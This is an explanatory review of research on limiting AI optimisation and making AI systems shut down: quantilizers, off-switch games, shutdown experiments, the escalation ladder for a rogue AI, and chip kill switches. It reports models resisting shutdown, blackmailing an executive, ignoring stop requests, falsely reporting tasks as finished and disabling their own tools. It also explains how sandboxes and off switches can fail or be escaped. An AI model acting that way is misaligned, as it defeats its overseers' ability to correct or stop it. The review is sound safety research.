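The quantilizer discards all but the best fraction q of the actions in a trusted distribution, which makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, this guarantees that the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. For example, suppose one trusted action in a million is harmful and q is 0.01. Among 100 million such actions, about 100 are harmful, and the quantilizer picks from the best million. In the worst case, all 100 are in that million, and the chance of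 picking a harmful one is one in ten thousand.

That risk may be acceptable for one decision but not for many. An agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in ten thousand chance of harm, has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once. The guarantee also weakens when harm takes several steps. Suppose stealing some data takes three independent steps, and an engineer would take each of them one time in a thousand. The engineer would complete the theft once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that chose each step separately with q = 0.01 could take each of them one time in ten, and complete the theft once in a thousand attempts. Choosing a whole plan at once would restore the limit of 1/q, but the designers would need a trusted distribution of whole plans. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

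Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the agent had to make a one-legged figure hop forward, but its score measured how far the figure leaned. An ordinary learning agent leaned so far that the figure fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the ordinary agent in all three tasks. They did much better than plain imitation only at hopping and only with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game, so the best q differed from task to task. The theoretical guarantee requires that the score never underestimate an action's true value by more than a fixed amount, and only the pinball task met this condition.

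A test on a weak agent could make q look safer than it is. If the agent predicts scores poorly, its top 1% is close to a random sample, and the harm rate stays near one in a million. A more capable agent may recognise that the harmful actions score highly and rank them all near the top, raising the rate to the limit of one in ten thousand. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold as given and leaves open how an agent might adapt it through experience.

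### Related limits in language models

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But "best-of-n" sampling, a common way of using language models, is closely related to it. Software draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so n corresponds to 1/q.

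*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how hard it is to choose the strength of such optimisation, using a calculation for a model with five possible outputs. The average true reward was 0.31 before optimisation. Optimising one imperfect score raised it to about 0.67, but optimising that score further lowered it to 0.40. With a different imperfect score, both optimisation and best-of-n selection reduced the true reward from the start. A mild setting is therefore not automatically safe, since even a little optimisation may be enough to make a bad output likely.

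*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps how many times more likely a new system can be to take an action than a safe older system. The method uses the older system's records to estimate the harm at each cap, starting with the strictest and loosening it until just before the estimate exceeds what the user will tolerate. In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biomolecular design problem. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Moderate caps slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts.

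Those moderate caps still allowed more than 60% of proposals to fail, which is tolerable only when failure does little harm. The guarantee holds on average, for losses with a known maximum, and assumes that the system keeps meeting the same kinds of situation. It also depends on the number of records, because the method allows for the next case being as bad as possible. Even with a cap that changes almost nothing, 1,000 records are too few to establish a rate of total failure much below one in a thousand.

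Developers also limit language models during training by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the behaviour of an earlier model. The strength of this penalty is another number they have to choose. *ARMOR* (2026) finds that an extreme setting penalises all departures alike, including useful ones. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) had trouble finding any fixed strength that worked. The penalty no longer restrained their agent once it discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning.

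In one experiment, an agent had a fixed allowance for departing from an earlier model over a whole conversation. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The smaller of the two allowances tested was just enough for the agent to adopt a behaviour that the earlier model would show in about one conversation in 22,000. The agent used most of it to learn to say nothing, because silence from the student counted as neutral and so earned a steady middling reward. Another model compared the conversations and rated the earlier model's teaching better 85% of the time. With twice the allowance, the agent fell silent more reliably, and the figure rose to 89%.

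Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. The limit still allowed the agent to behave this way because the earlier model only imitates people and so cannot rule out everything they would never do. A quantilizer has the same weakness if its trusted distribution comes from such a model. Suppose people take a harmful action one time in a million, but the model gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer could take that action one time in a hundred.

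Cohen and colleagues show that, for an idealised imitator, more training data increases the safe allowance extremely slowly, because simple situations that have never occurred before keep turning up. They propose a more pessimistic imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure what people would do, but nobody has a practical way to build one.

### Caps and "good enough"

Another way to make an agent less extreme is to cap its reward. If an agent gets one point for each paperclip it makes, up to ten a day, an eleventh earns it nothing. The agent might still make more than ten, because it can never be certain that it has made ten.

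Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that it has made ten paperclips and a 1% chance that it has made only nine. Its expected score is 9.99. A recount that raises its confidence to 99.9% would bring the expected score to 9.999. If nothing else affects the score, even this tiny gain justifies using any amount of resources, including on a larger factory, guards and another recount. A commenter in the 2011 LessWrong discussion suspected that a capped agent would wipe out all life to prevent interference with its future production.

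Another commenter replied that the designers would also have to limit the resources the agent spends on checking, then limit how it checks that limit, and so on in an "infinite tower of limits". That seems too pessimistic. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.001 points, the first is worthwhile because it gains 0.009, but a second that raised confidence to 99.99% would gain only 0.0009, so the agent stops without needing further limits. But the designers have to choose the penalty as well as the cap, and the penalty covers only the resources they thought to count.

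Satisficing goes further than a cap, because the agent accepts any plan whose expected score is good enough. With a threshold of 9.9, the paperclip agent can stop without a recount. With a threshold of 9.99999, it may have to guard against theft, power cuts and people who might change its orders. Even a low threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose. MIRI describes the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that plan would easily meet the threshold. A quantilizer is less likely to build one if people rarely would.

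A weak agent can make a cap or threshold look safer than it is. The agent may stop after one recount only because it has no other way to become more certain. A more capable agent with the same objective might copy itself to other machines or prevent people from switching it off if doing so raised its expected score even slightly.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that limiting the amount of optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it weakens an agent's planning on every task, including harmless ones. The paper describes a narrower limit on how far ahead the agent learns to plan. During training, the agent learns nothing from outcomes beyond a set horizon, so training does not reward it for elaborate schemes that succeed only later. The paper cites experiments in which this limit, combined with overseers approving or rejecting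 individual steps, prevented language-model agents from gaming their reward over several steps. Developers still have to choose the horizon. A longer one leaves room for longer schemes, while a shorter one makes useful long projects depend more on whether the overseers recognise a good early step.

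## Designing a system to accept being switched off

An agent that gains anything by continuing to run has a reason to keep people from switching it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes the leading statement of the shutdown problem, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The agent should:

- shut down when someone presses its shutdown button
- not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button
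- otherwise pursue its goals competently.

A machine that does no useful work can easily meet the first two conditions, so the hard part is meeting all three at once. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues framed the problem more broadly. They wanted a "corrigible" agent, which should also not deceive its programmers, should tend to repair a broken shutdown button, and should preserve people's ability to shut it down as it changes.

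### Why most goals favour staying on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the basic argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot sent for coffee succeeds 95% of the time, and someone switches it off on the other trips. If disabling the switch first would raise its success rate to 99%, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will disable it, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The same reasoning applies to a system designed to cure cancer or calculate digits of pi. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate step.

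*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment on game-playing agents that earned reward for finding new things. Dying only sent the agents back to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued mathematically in 2023 that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that the agent could have learned any goal that fits its training, and that all such goals are equally likely. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, any goal that makes shutdown the best choice can be turned into an equally likely one that makes it a bad choice, by swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state in which the agent can remain. With nine such states, each goal that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so at most about one goal in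 ten favours shutdown.

Thorstad objects that training also shapes behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably leave an albino snake alone, even if it has never encountered one. This is a strong objection to treating all the goals as equally likely, but Russell's argument doesn't need that assumption.

Thorstad objects to Russell's argument because an agent may have several goals. If it also values people's wishes, it may lose more by resisting shutdown than it gains. A catastrophe would also set back most goals, so an agent that generally avoids shutdown might still accept it when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. Russell's argument therefore establishes a common incentive to resist shutdown, but other parts of the agent's objective could outweigh it. Researchers have proposed several ways to make sure that they do.

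### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed cancelling the incentive with a bonus. If someone presses the button, the agent receives

bonus = expected score if nobody presses − expected score if someone presses

If an agent expects a score of 10 from working and 0 from shutting down, a bonus of 10 for shutting down makes the two outcomes equal. The agent then has no reason to spend effort preventing or causing a press of the off switch.

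Soares and colleagues analysed this approach and found that it did not produce a corrigible agent. An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. If the agent would lose 0.1 points by repairing a broken button, it leaves the button broken. If the agent writes a program to help with its work, it has no reason to give that program an off switch.

The bonus can also reward manipulation. Suppose the agent's project has an even chance of being worth 20 or nothing, so its expected score is 10. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the project fails, the button stays unpressed only when the project succeeds. The expected score "if nobody presses" is then 20, and so is the bonus. The agent has doubled its expected score without improving the project. Calculating the bonus at the moment of the press would prevent this particular trick, because the agent would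 know by then that the project had failed, and the bonus would be zero.

An indifferent agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, because the bonus makes up for whatever it loses when someone does. An agent moving customer records between databases would then have no reason to work in an order that leaves the data usable after a stop, unless its designers rewarded that separately.

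### Interruptions during learning

Indifference applies to an agent that already has a goal and plans around it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) studied what an agent learns when people keep interrupting it during training. Perez summarises their finding that the agent may learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and that only some learning algorithms can be made "safely interruptible".

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting one indoors. On half of its trips it rains, and someone switches the robot off halfway and carries it back in, so the trip earns nothing. Trips therefore average 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers value the trips more. If it could disable its off switch, it might learn to do that instead.

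The remedy is to make the robot learn as if nobody would interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already does this. It estimates the value of each step from the best action available afterwards, even if a person then forced the robot to do something else. Halfway through a trip, the best action is still to fetch the box, so the trip keeps its value of 10. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, so interruptions lower its estimates. A small change to Sarsa corrects this.

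The designers still have to choose how often to interrupt. If they interrupted every trip, the robot would never learn the value of completing one. A safely interruptible robot keeps going out in the rain because it doesn't learn from being carried in, so someone has to keep stopping it. The result covers only what an agent learns from interruptions, so it gives no protection against an agent that can work out from a description what its off switch does.

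### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to give an agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but does not know exactly what those preferences are. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot's proposed action is worth +1 to a person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot instead defers to the person, and the person never errs, they allow the action when it is good and otherwise switch the robot off, which is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the switch working.

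Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε (epsilon). Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × ε = 0.6 − ε

This is better than 0.2 only while ε is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, it should defer while ε is below 1 − p, which means the person errs less often than the robot would by acting alone. A robot that is 95% sure should defer only to people who err less than 5% of the time, and a completely certain robot has no reason to defer to anyone.

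Overconfidence removes the protection an off switch provides. Suppose a good action scores 1, a bad one scores −1, and being switched off scores 0. A robot that is 99% sure an action is good will ignore a person who errs 5% of the time, because it expects to score higher by acting on its own judgment. If the action is really good only 60% of the time, the robot scores 0.2 on average, when it could have scored 0.55 by deferring to the person.

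Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a similar result for robots that learn a person's preferences from their choices. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot must represent its own uncertainty or it will avoid supervision. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred.

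Benavoli and colleagues also find a problem in how developers collect such choices. People who compare two answers from a language model usually have to pick one, even when each is better in a different way. They may then pick differently on different days, which makes a reasonable person look unreliable. In the game, this raises the robot's estimate of ε and weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say they cannot rank the answers.

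Conitzer adds that people must be able to judge when to stop an AI and be willing to do it. They may be tempted to leave a dangerous system running because it is useful. The robot in the game cannot correct for this if it has underestimated how often people give in.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proved three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. In words, they are:

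- An agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers what will happen after a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will often accept a cost now in order to influence the button later.

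For example, suppose an agent's expected score is 8 if it keeps running and 5 if it shuts down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 30% chance that someone presses it, so its expected score is 7.1. Interfering with the button would cut that chance to 10% and raise the expected score to 7.7. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.6 points to interfere. Making the agent less patient or less sensitive to differences in score would weaken this incentive, but would also make it worse at its job.

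The theorems assume that the agent cares about the consequences of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. Thorstad disputes this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but still prefer to obey once someone asks it to stop. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about consequences should become more willing to shut down.

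This reply works for an agent that cares enough about what people want, as the robot in the off-switch game does. But we most need an off switch when training has failed to produce such an agent. Thornley argues that it would also be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to interfering with the switch. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly obedient agent can still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning. That may well be true of most agents, and it is a reason to expect to need the switch less often, but it doesn't help make the switch work.

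### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would rather collect five coins than three before a shutdown at noon, but it would have no preference between shutting down at noon and at midnight.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. An agent indifferent between three coins by noon and eight by midnight would prefer the noon option if it included a fourth coin, whereas an agent with no preference would still have none. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. They let the agent care about its work however long it runs, without giving it a reason to give up anything for a longer or shorter run.

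To train this, Thornley and his co-workers let an agent play the same small game many times and reduce its reward each time it repeats a length it has already chosen often. The agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can within each one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) scored the trained agents on "neutrality" and "usefulness". Neutrality is highest when the agent chooses every length equally often. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90:10 split about 0.47. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available for its chosen length. In gridworlds, the agents came close to the maximum on both.

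Thorstad points out that an agent can be rated fully useful while collecting few coins. In one gridworld, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the longer game offered 100 coins and the shorter one a single coin, the neutral agent would average about 50 and still be rated fully useful, because the measure compares it only with agents that played for the same number of steps.

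Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting. The size of the loss depends on how easily the agent can choose its own running time. If the operator sets the running time and changing it takes effort, a neutral agent has little to randomise over and can simply work. But if a task often requires the agent to keep itself running, for example by renewing a server lease, an agent that renewed it only half the time would be a poor worker. Gridworld experiments also cannot show whether the effects of the training would last in an agent that understood much more about its situation.

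### Why no fixed penalty is enough

A simpler idea is to subtract points for disobeying a stop command. Benavoli and colleagues show why no fixed penalty is always enough. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each task and loses 10 for disobeying. With five tasks left, it will obey, since it could gain only 5 points by carrying on. With 20 tasks left, it would gain 20 points and lose 10, so it will disobey. If the penalty is raised to 1,000, the agent will still disobey when it has more than 1,000 tasks left.

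An infinite penalty doesn't work on an ordinary scale either. Benavoli and colleagues treat obedience as a bonus, which is equivalent to a penalty for disobedience. If the bonus is infinite, an obedient agent scores infinity whether its work is good or bad, so it has no reason to prefer good work.

One solution is to give the agent two separate scores, one for obeying the stop command and one for its work, and to use the work score only to break ties. No amount of good work can then make up for disobeying. The obedience score has to depend on whether the person has asked for a stop, since the agent should otherwise keep running. This is difficult to learn from examples. If the examples leave out whether the person had asked for a stop, the agent learns that shutting down is always good or always bad, depending on which was more common in the examples.

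The argument against a fixed penalty assumes that the total reward from the agent's work has no limit. If the designers capped that total at 1 point, a penalty of 2 would be enough. But a cap has the drawbacks that the paperclip example showed.

A strict ranking causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. It might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a stop command easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear. But an agent might still give up all useful work to reduce its chance of missing a command from one in a million to one in a billion. They leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system, and their approach relies on the surrounding equipment to reach a safe state after the agent obeys.

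### An AI whose first goal is to shut down

Building on earlier work by others, Conitzer proposes giving an AI the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. A system too weak to reach its off switch would do the useful work instead. A system capable enough to be dangerous would reach the switch and turn itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

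The AI works in a sandbox inside a larger sandbox, and the off switch is in the space between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as hard to escape as they can, and the inner one weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it. For instance, if they fear that the AI might gain unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. If they fear that it might manipulate people, they can give it puzzles about what other people are thinking. Solving these should be easier than manipulating someone, and should give the AI access to the switch.

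Suppose designers could measure capability on a single scale and danger began at 80. An inner sandbox that opened at 60 would leave a reasonable margin. If it opened at 30, many harmless systems would switch themselves off, and if it opened at 90, a dangerous system could remain inside and do harm through its normal contact with people. In practice, designers have to consider many abilities, each needing its own way out, and may overlook one.

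Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI under this scheme, but the proof needs strong assumptions. In the example, every system above 60 must be able to open the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between 60 and 80 before they build a stronger one, so a jump from 55 to 85 would defeat the scheme. The tested system must press the switch at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems.

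Conitzer himself doubts that people would stop. They might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again until the AI did its job, which would defeat the purpose. OpenAI quickly resumed testing in July 2026 after agents had taken over its package service, which supports this worry.

He raises several other objections:

- The AI might choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or first create other AIs to make sure that it stays off. An impact penalty might help to prevent this.
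- If its training taught it to complete every objective, it might postpone the shutdown until it had finished its work, and make major changes to the world in the meantime.
- It might waste its time looking for a way out, although Conitzer thinks designers could make giving up the better choice after a short attempt.
- People might come to depend on an AI that works for years and then finds its way to the switch. He therefore prefers puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves.

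He presents the valve as an addition to other safeguards. But it gives the AI a reason to practise escaping from sandboxes, and if the AI turns out to have a different goal, the outer sandbox has to withstand the escape skills it has practised.

### Whether today's models resist

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the largest experiment on shutdown resistance, with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. They gave each model a list of maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when their instructions didn't tell them to allow the shutdown.

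An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is worrying because developers usually intend the system prompt to take precedence.

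These models may have been trying to finish the task rather than to survive. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining more clearly how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which should have made a model trying to preserve itself resist more. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) also warns that a model's choice to keep running in a test does not show that it has a goal of self-preservation. But an agent that keeps working after being told to stop, even if only to finish its task, is still out of its operator's control.

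Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed each model in a fictional company where emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Perez reports that five leading models blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. In another version, which the researchers called extremely contrived, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life. The researchers had built these situations to provoke misconduct, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

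In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents in more realistic scenarios with no malicious instructions. Perez gives the misconduct rate as 15.8% when the motive was resisting shutdown, among the lowest of the motives examined, and 26.0% when it was minimising effort. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour and used another language model to judge the results, so 15.8% is not an estimate for everyday work.

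### Stop requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conditions closer to everyday use. The researchers inserted a request to stop at various points in records of agents doing programming tasks, and recorded what the model did next. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They tested seven models with 63,000 requests in all, drawn from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions.

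Models failed to comply with 0.8% of direct requests to stop on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the real sessions. These rates are far lower than in the earlier experiments, but the tests differ too much to show that models have improved. Schlatter and colleagues, for example, at first only warned their models that a shutdown was coming. A low rate can still be a problem when an operator has many agents. If 3.6% of 1,200 agents ignored a stop command, about 43 would carry on.

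Before they added the signature check, the researchers had run a smaller test with plain requests. They had also planted false stop requests in files and database results that the agents read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to obey a genuine stop, with signature check | Failed to obey a genuine stop, without it | Obeyed a planted stop, without it |
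|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature, models that missed fewer genuine stop requests mostly obeyed more planted ones. Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request but also most of the planted ones, while Qwen ignored all the planted requests and almost half of the genuine ones. The signature gives agents a better way to tell the two apart, and Fable 5's missed stops fell from 23.0% to 0.0%. However, the researchers also added instructions that named the operator and listed the possible responses, including one for stopping. These may explain some of the improvement, as clearer instructions did in Google DeepMind's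 experiment.

Agents sometimes disobeyed stop requests that had valid signatures. In the real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents prioritized unfinished work. On SWE-bench, Kimi K3 responded to a stop request that mentioned its budget by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But in about 18% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop and then chose the command for postponing. A simpler set of commands might prevent many of these failures.

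Four of the seven models obeyed every request in the real sessions, which were also harder to recognise as tests than the benchmarks were. With 3,000 requests per model, this is good evidence that these models rarely ignore a clear request during programming. It is weaker evidence about agents with hidden goals. The experiment also gave agents no chance to prevent a request from being sent, and its scoring would have given full marks to an agent that persuaded its operator not to press the button.

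### Agents that stop for the wrong person

If an agent is trained to accept every instruction to stop, anyone who can reach it can disable it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty invited researchers tried to break agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat service. One of these agents shut itself down for an impostor. Perez notes that it had judged the impostor's identity mainly by his display name and the tone of his messages.

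Another agent had no tool for deleting a message that someone wanted kept secret, so it disabled its own email program. It lost its email without making sure the secret was gone. The researchers were looking for failures, so such cases show what can happen but not how often.

Requiring a signature for every stop would block impostors, but it could also prevent a necessary stop if the person who noticed a danger did not have the key. The level of proof required could instead depend on how much harm a mistaken action would do. A short pause usually does little harm, so an agent could pause at the request of anyone on its owner's team. Deleting files and transferring privileges are much harder to undo and unnecessary for stopping, so they should require a signature even when the request looks like part of a shutdown.

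The operator also needs to check that the agent has stopped. Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported finishing a task when they had not. Their software also prompted each agent to look for new work every 30 minutes by default, so an agent that merely said it was shutting down could soon be active again.

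## Shutting a system down from outside

An operator who cannot rely on an agent to stop itself can take away something it needs, such as its account, network connection, computer or electricity. But other people often depend on the same connection or power supply, so a broader shutdown usually causes more collateral damage.

### Levels of intervention

Feldgoise and colleagues describe stops at several "intervention levels", which range from the hardware beneath an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an owner with the technical ability to carry out the stop, who may not be the AI's developer. The owner can often choose between a narrow stop and a broad one, as in these examples:

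| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Suspend one customer's account | Withdraw the model from everyone | Developer |
| Tools and services | Revoke one digital key | Revoke every key the agent's software holds | Company using the agent |
| Network | Block one address | Cut the connections between many addresses | Network or cloud company |
| Computing hardware | Disconnect one chip | Shut down a whole data centre | Data centre operator |
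| Electricity | Switch off one server | Cut the data centre off from the grid | Data centre operator or utility |

If a criminal uses one account to write malicious software, the developer can suspend that account without affecting anyone else. An agent that has escaped and rented servers under several false names is much harder to stop. If nobody can tell which servers it is using, the only sure way to stop it locally may be to shut down the whole data centre, including the hospital record and shop payment systems that run there.

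Stopping a system at one level can also leave the rest of it running, because an agent's program and the model it calls usually run on different companies' servers, as Perez points out. If the cloud company shuts down the program, someone can start it again elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs investigators need.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers a local shutdown technically trivial. "You literally unplug a cable," he says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* He thinks local shutdowns could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but calls a global shutdown almost impossible. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), powerful systems have no single plug to pull because they run across many computers.

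### The escalation ladder

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, describe six increasingly drastic responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. Each can fail:

1. **Detection.** The developer or the company using the system notices the problem. This fails if the system hides what it is doing or nobody is watching closely enough.
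2. **Voluntary disconnection.** The developer or cloud company cuts the system's network connection and revokes its credentials. The agent may have other accounts and keys that nobody knows about.
3. **Shutting down the model.** The developer stops the model itself, but copies may be running on computers it does not control.
4. **Shutting down the facility.** The data centre operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court could order the operator to act, but that takes time.
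5. **Forced network disconnection.** Officials have to reach many private companies, and one missed connection can keep the system online. Their legal powers are untested, poorly suited to the task, or both.
6. **Cutting off the electricity.** Backup power may keep the facility running, or the agent may reach computers in another country.

Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, trains it further for hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the agent falsifies its logs. The agent has also created credentials that nobody has listed, and the model's original developer has no control over the modified version. The first three steps have failed, so someone must persuade or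 compel the data centre to act.

The scenario is deliberately a medium-sized emergency, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were under threat. It is also plausible, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A rogue system could therefore run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could have trained it.

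Cutting off a data centre's grid power is an unreliable last resort because backup power can keep the servers running. Colgan and colleagues report that this happened in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Hale reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (2026) that the department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave in July 2026, to leave more grid power for air conditioning. To stop a system in a data centre with backup power, someone also has to switch off the generators or let them run out of fuel. An operator willing to switch off the generators could shut down the servers instead, so cutting the grid connection helps mainly when the operator refuses and has little backup power.

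The law is a further obstacle. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could legally cut a data centre's power quickly. Officials might eventually get a court order, but Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that a rogue agent might use the delay to copy itself elsewhere. If finding the data centre takes a day, getting the order takes two, and the generators have fuel for two more, the agent has five days to copy itself. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than this.

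Several steps can also fail together. A capable system might deceive the people who would order a shutdown, falsify what they see and take over the computers that would carry out the order. Six steps therefore offer much less protection than they would if each failed independently.

### Off switches built into chips

Officials can't cut the power to chips they can't find. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission, much as the chemical plant's valve closes unless current holds it open. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which work as follows:

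1. The block generates a long random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

The number is different each time, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The chip needs only a public key to check the signature, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie mainly wants to prevent a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips.

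The main setting is how long a licence lasts. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggests to Hall that chips could require a message every minute. This would stop a dangerous system quickly, but a two-minute network fault would also halt every chip it affected. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore communications or even deliver licences on a storage device. However, a dangerous system could keep running for days after the authoriser stopped renewing its licences. It might run even longer if it used the chips lightly, because the allowance is measured in operations, not hours.

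The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. Unless backup power kept the chip running, even a brief power cut would therefore stop it until it received a new licence.

The authoriser's keys are another weak point. An attacker who destroyed every copy would stop the chips permanently, while one who stole the keys could keep the chips running indefinitely. Keeping more backup copies reduces the first risk but makes theft easier. Petrie also recommends requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. If three out of five must approve, a thief needs three keys, but a deliberate stop also requires three parties to refuse. Requiring all five would make theft harder, but any one party could then shut down every chip by refusing.

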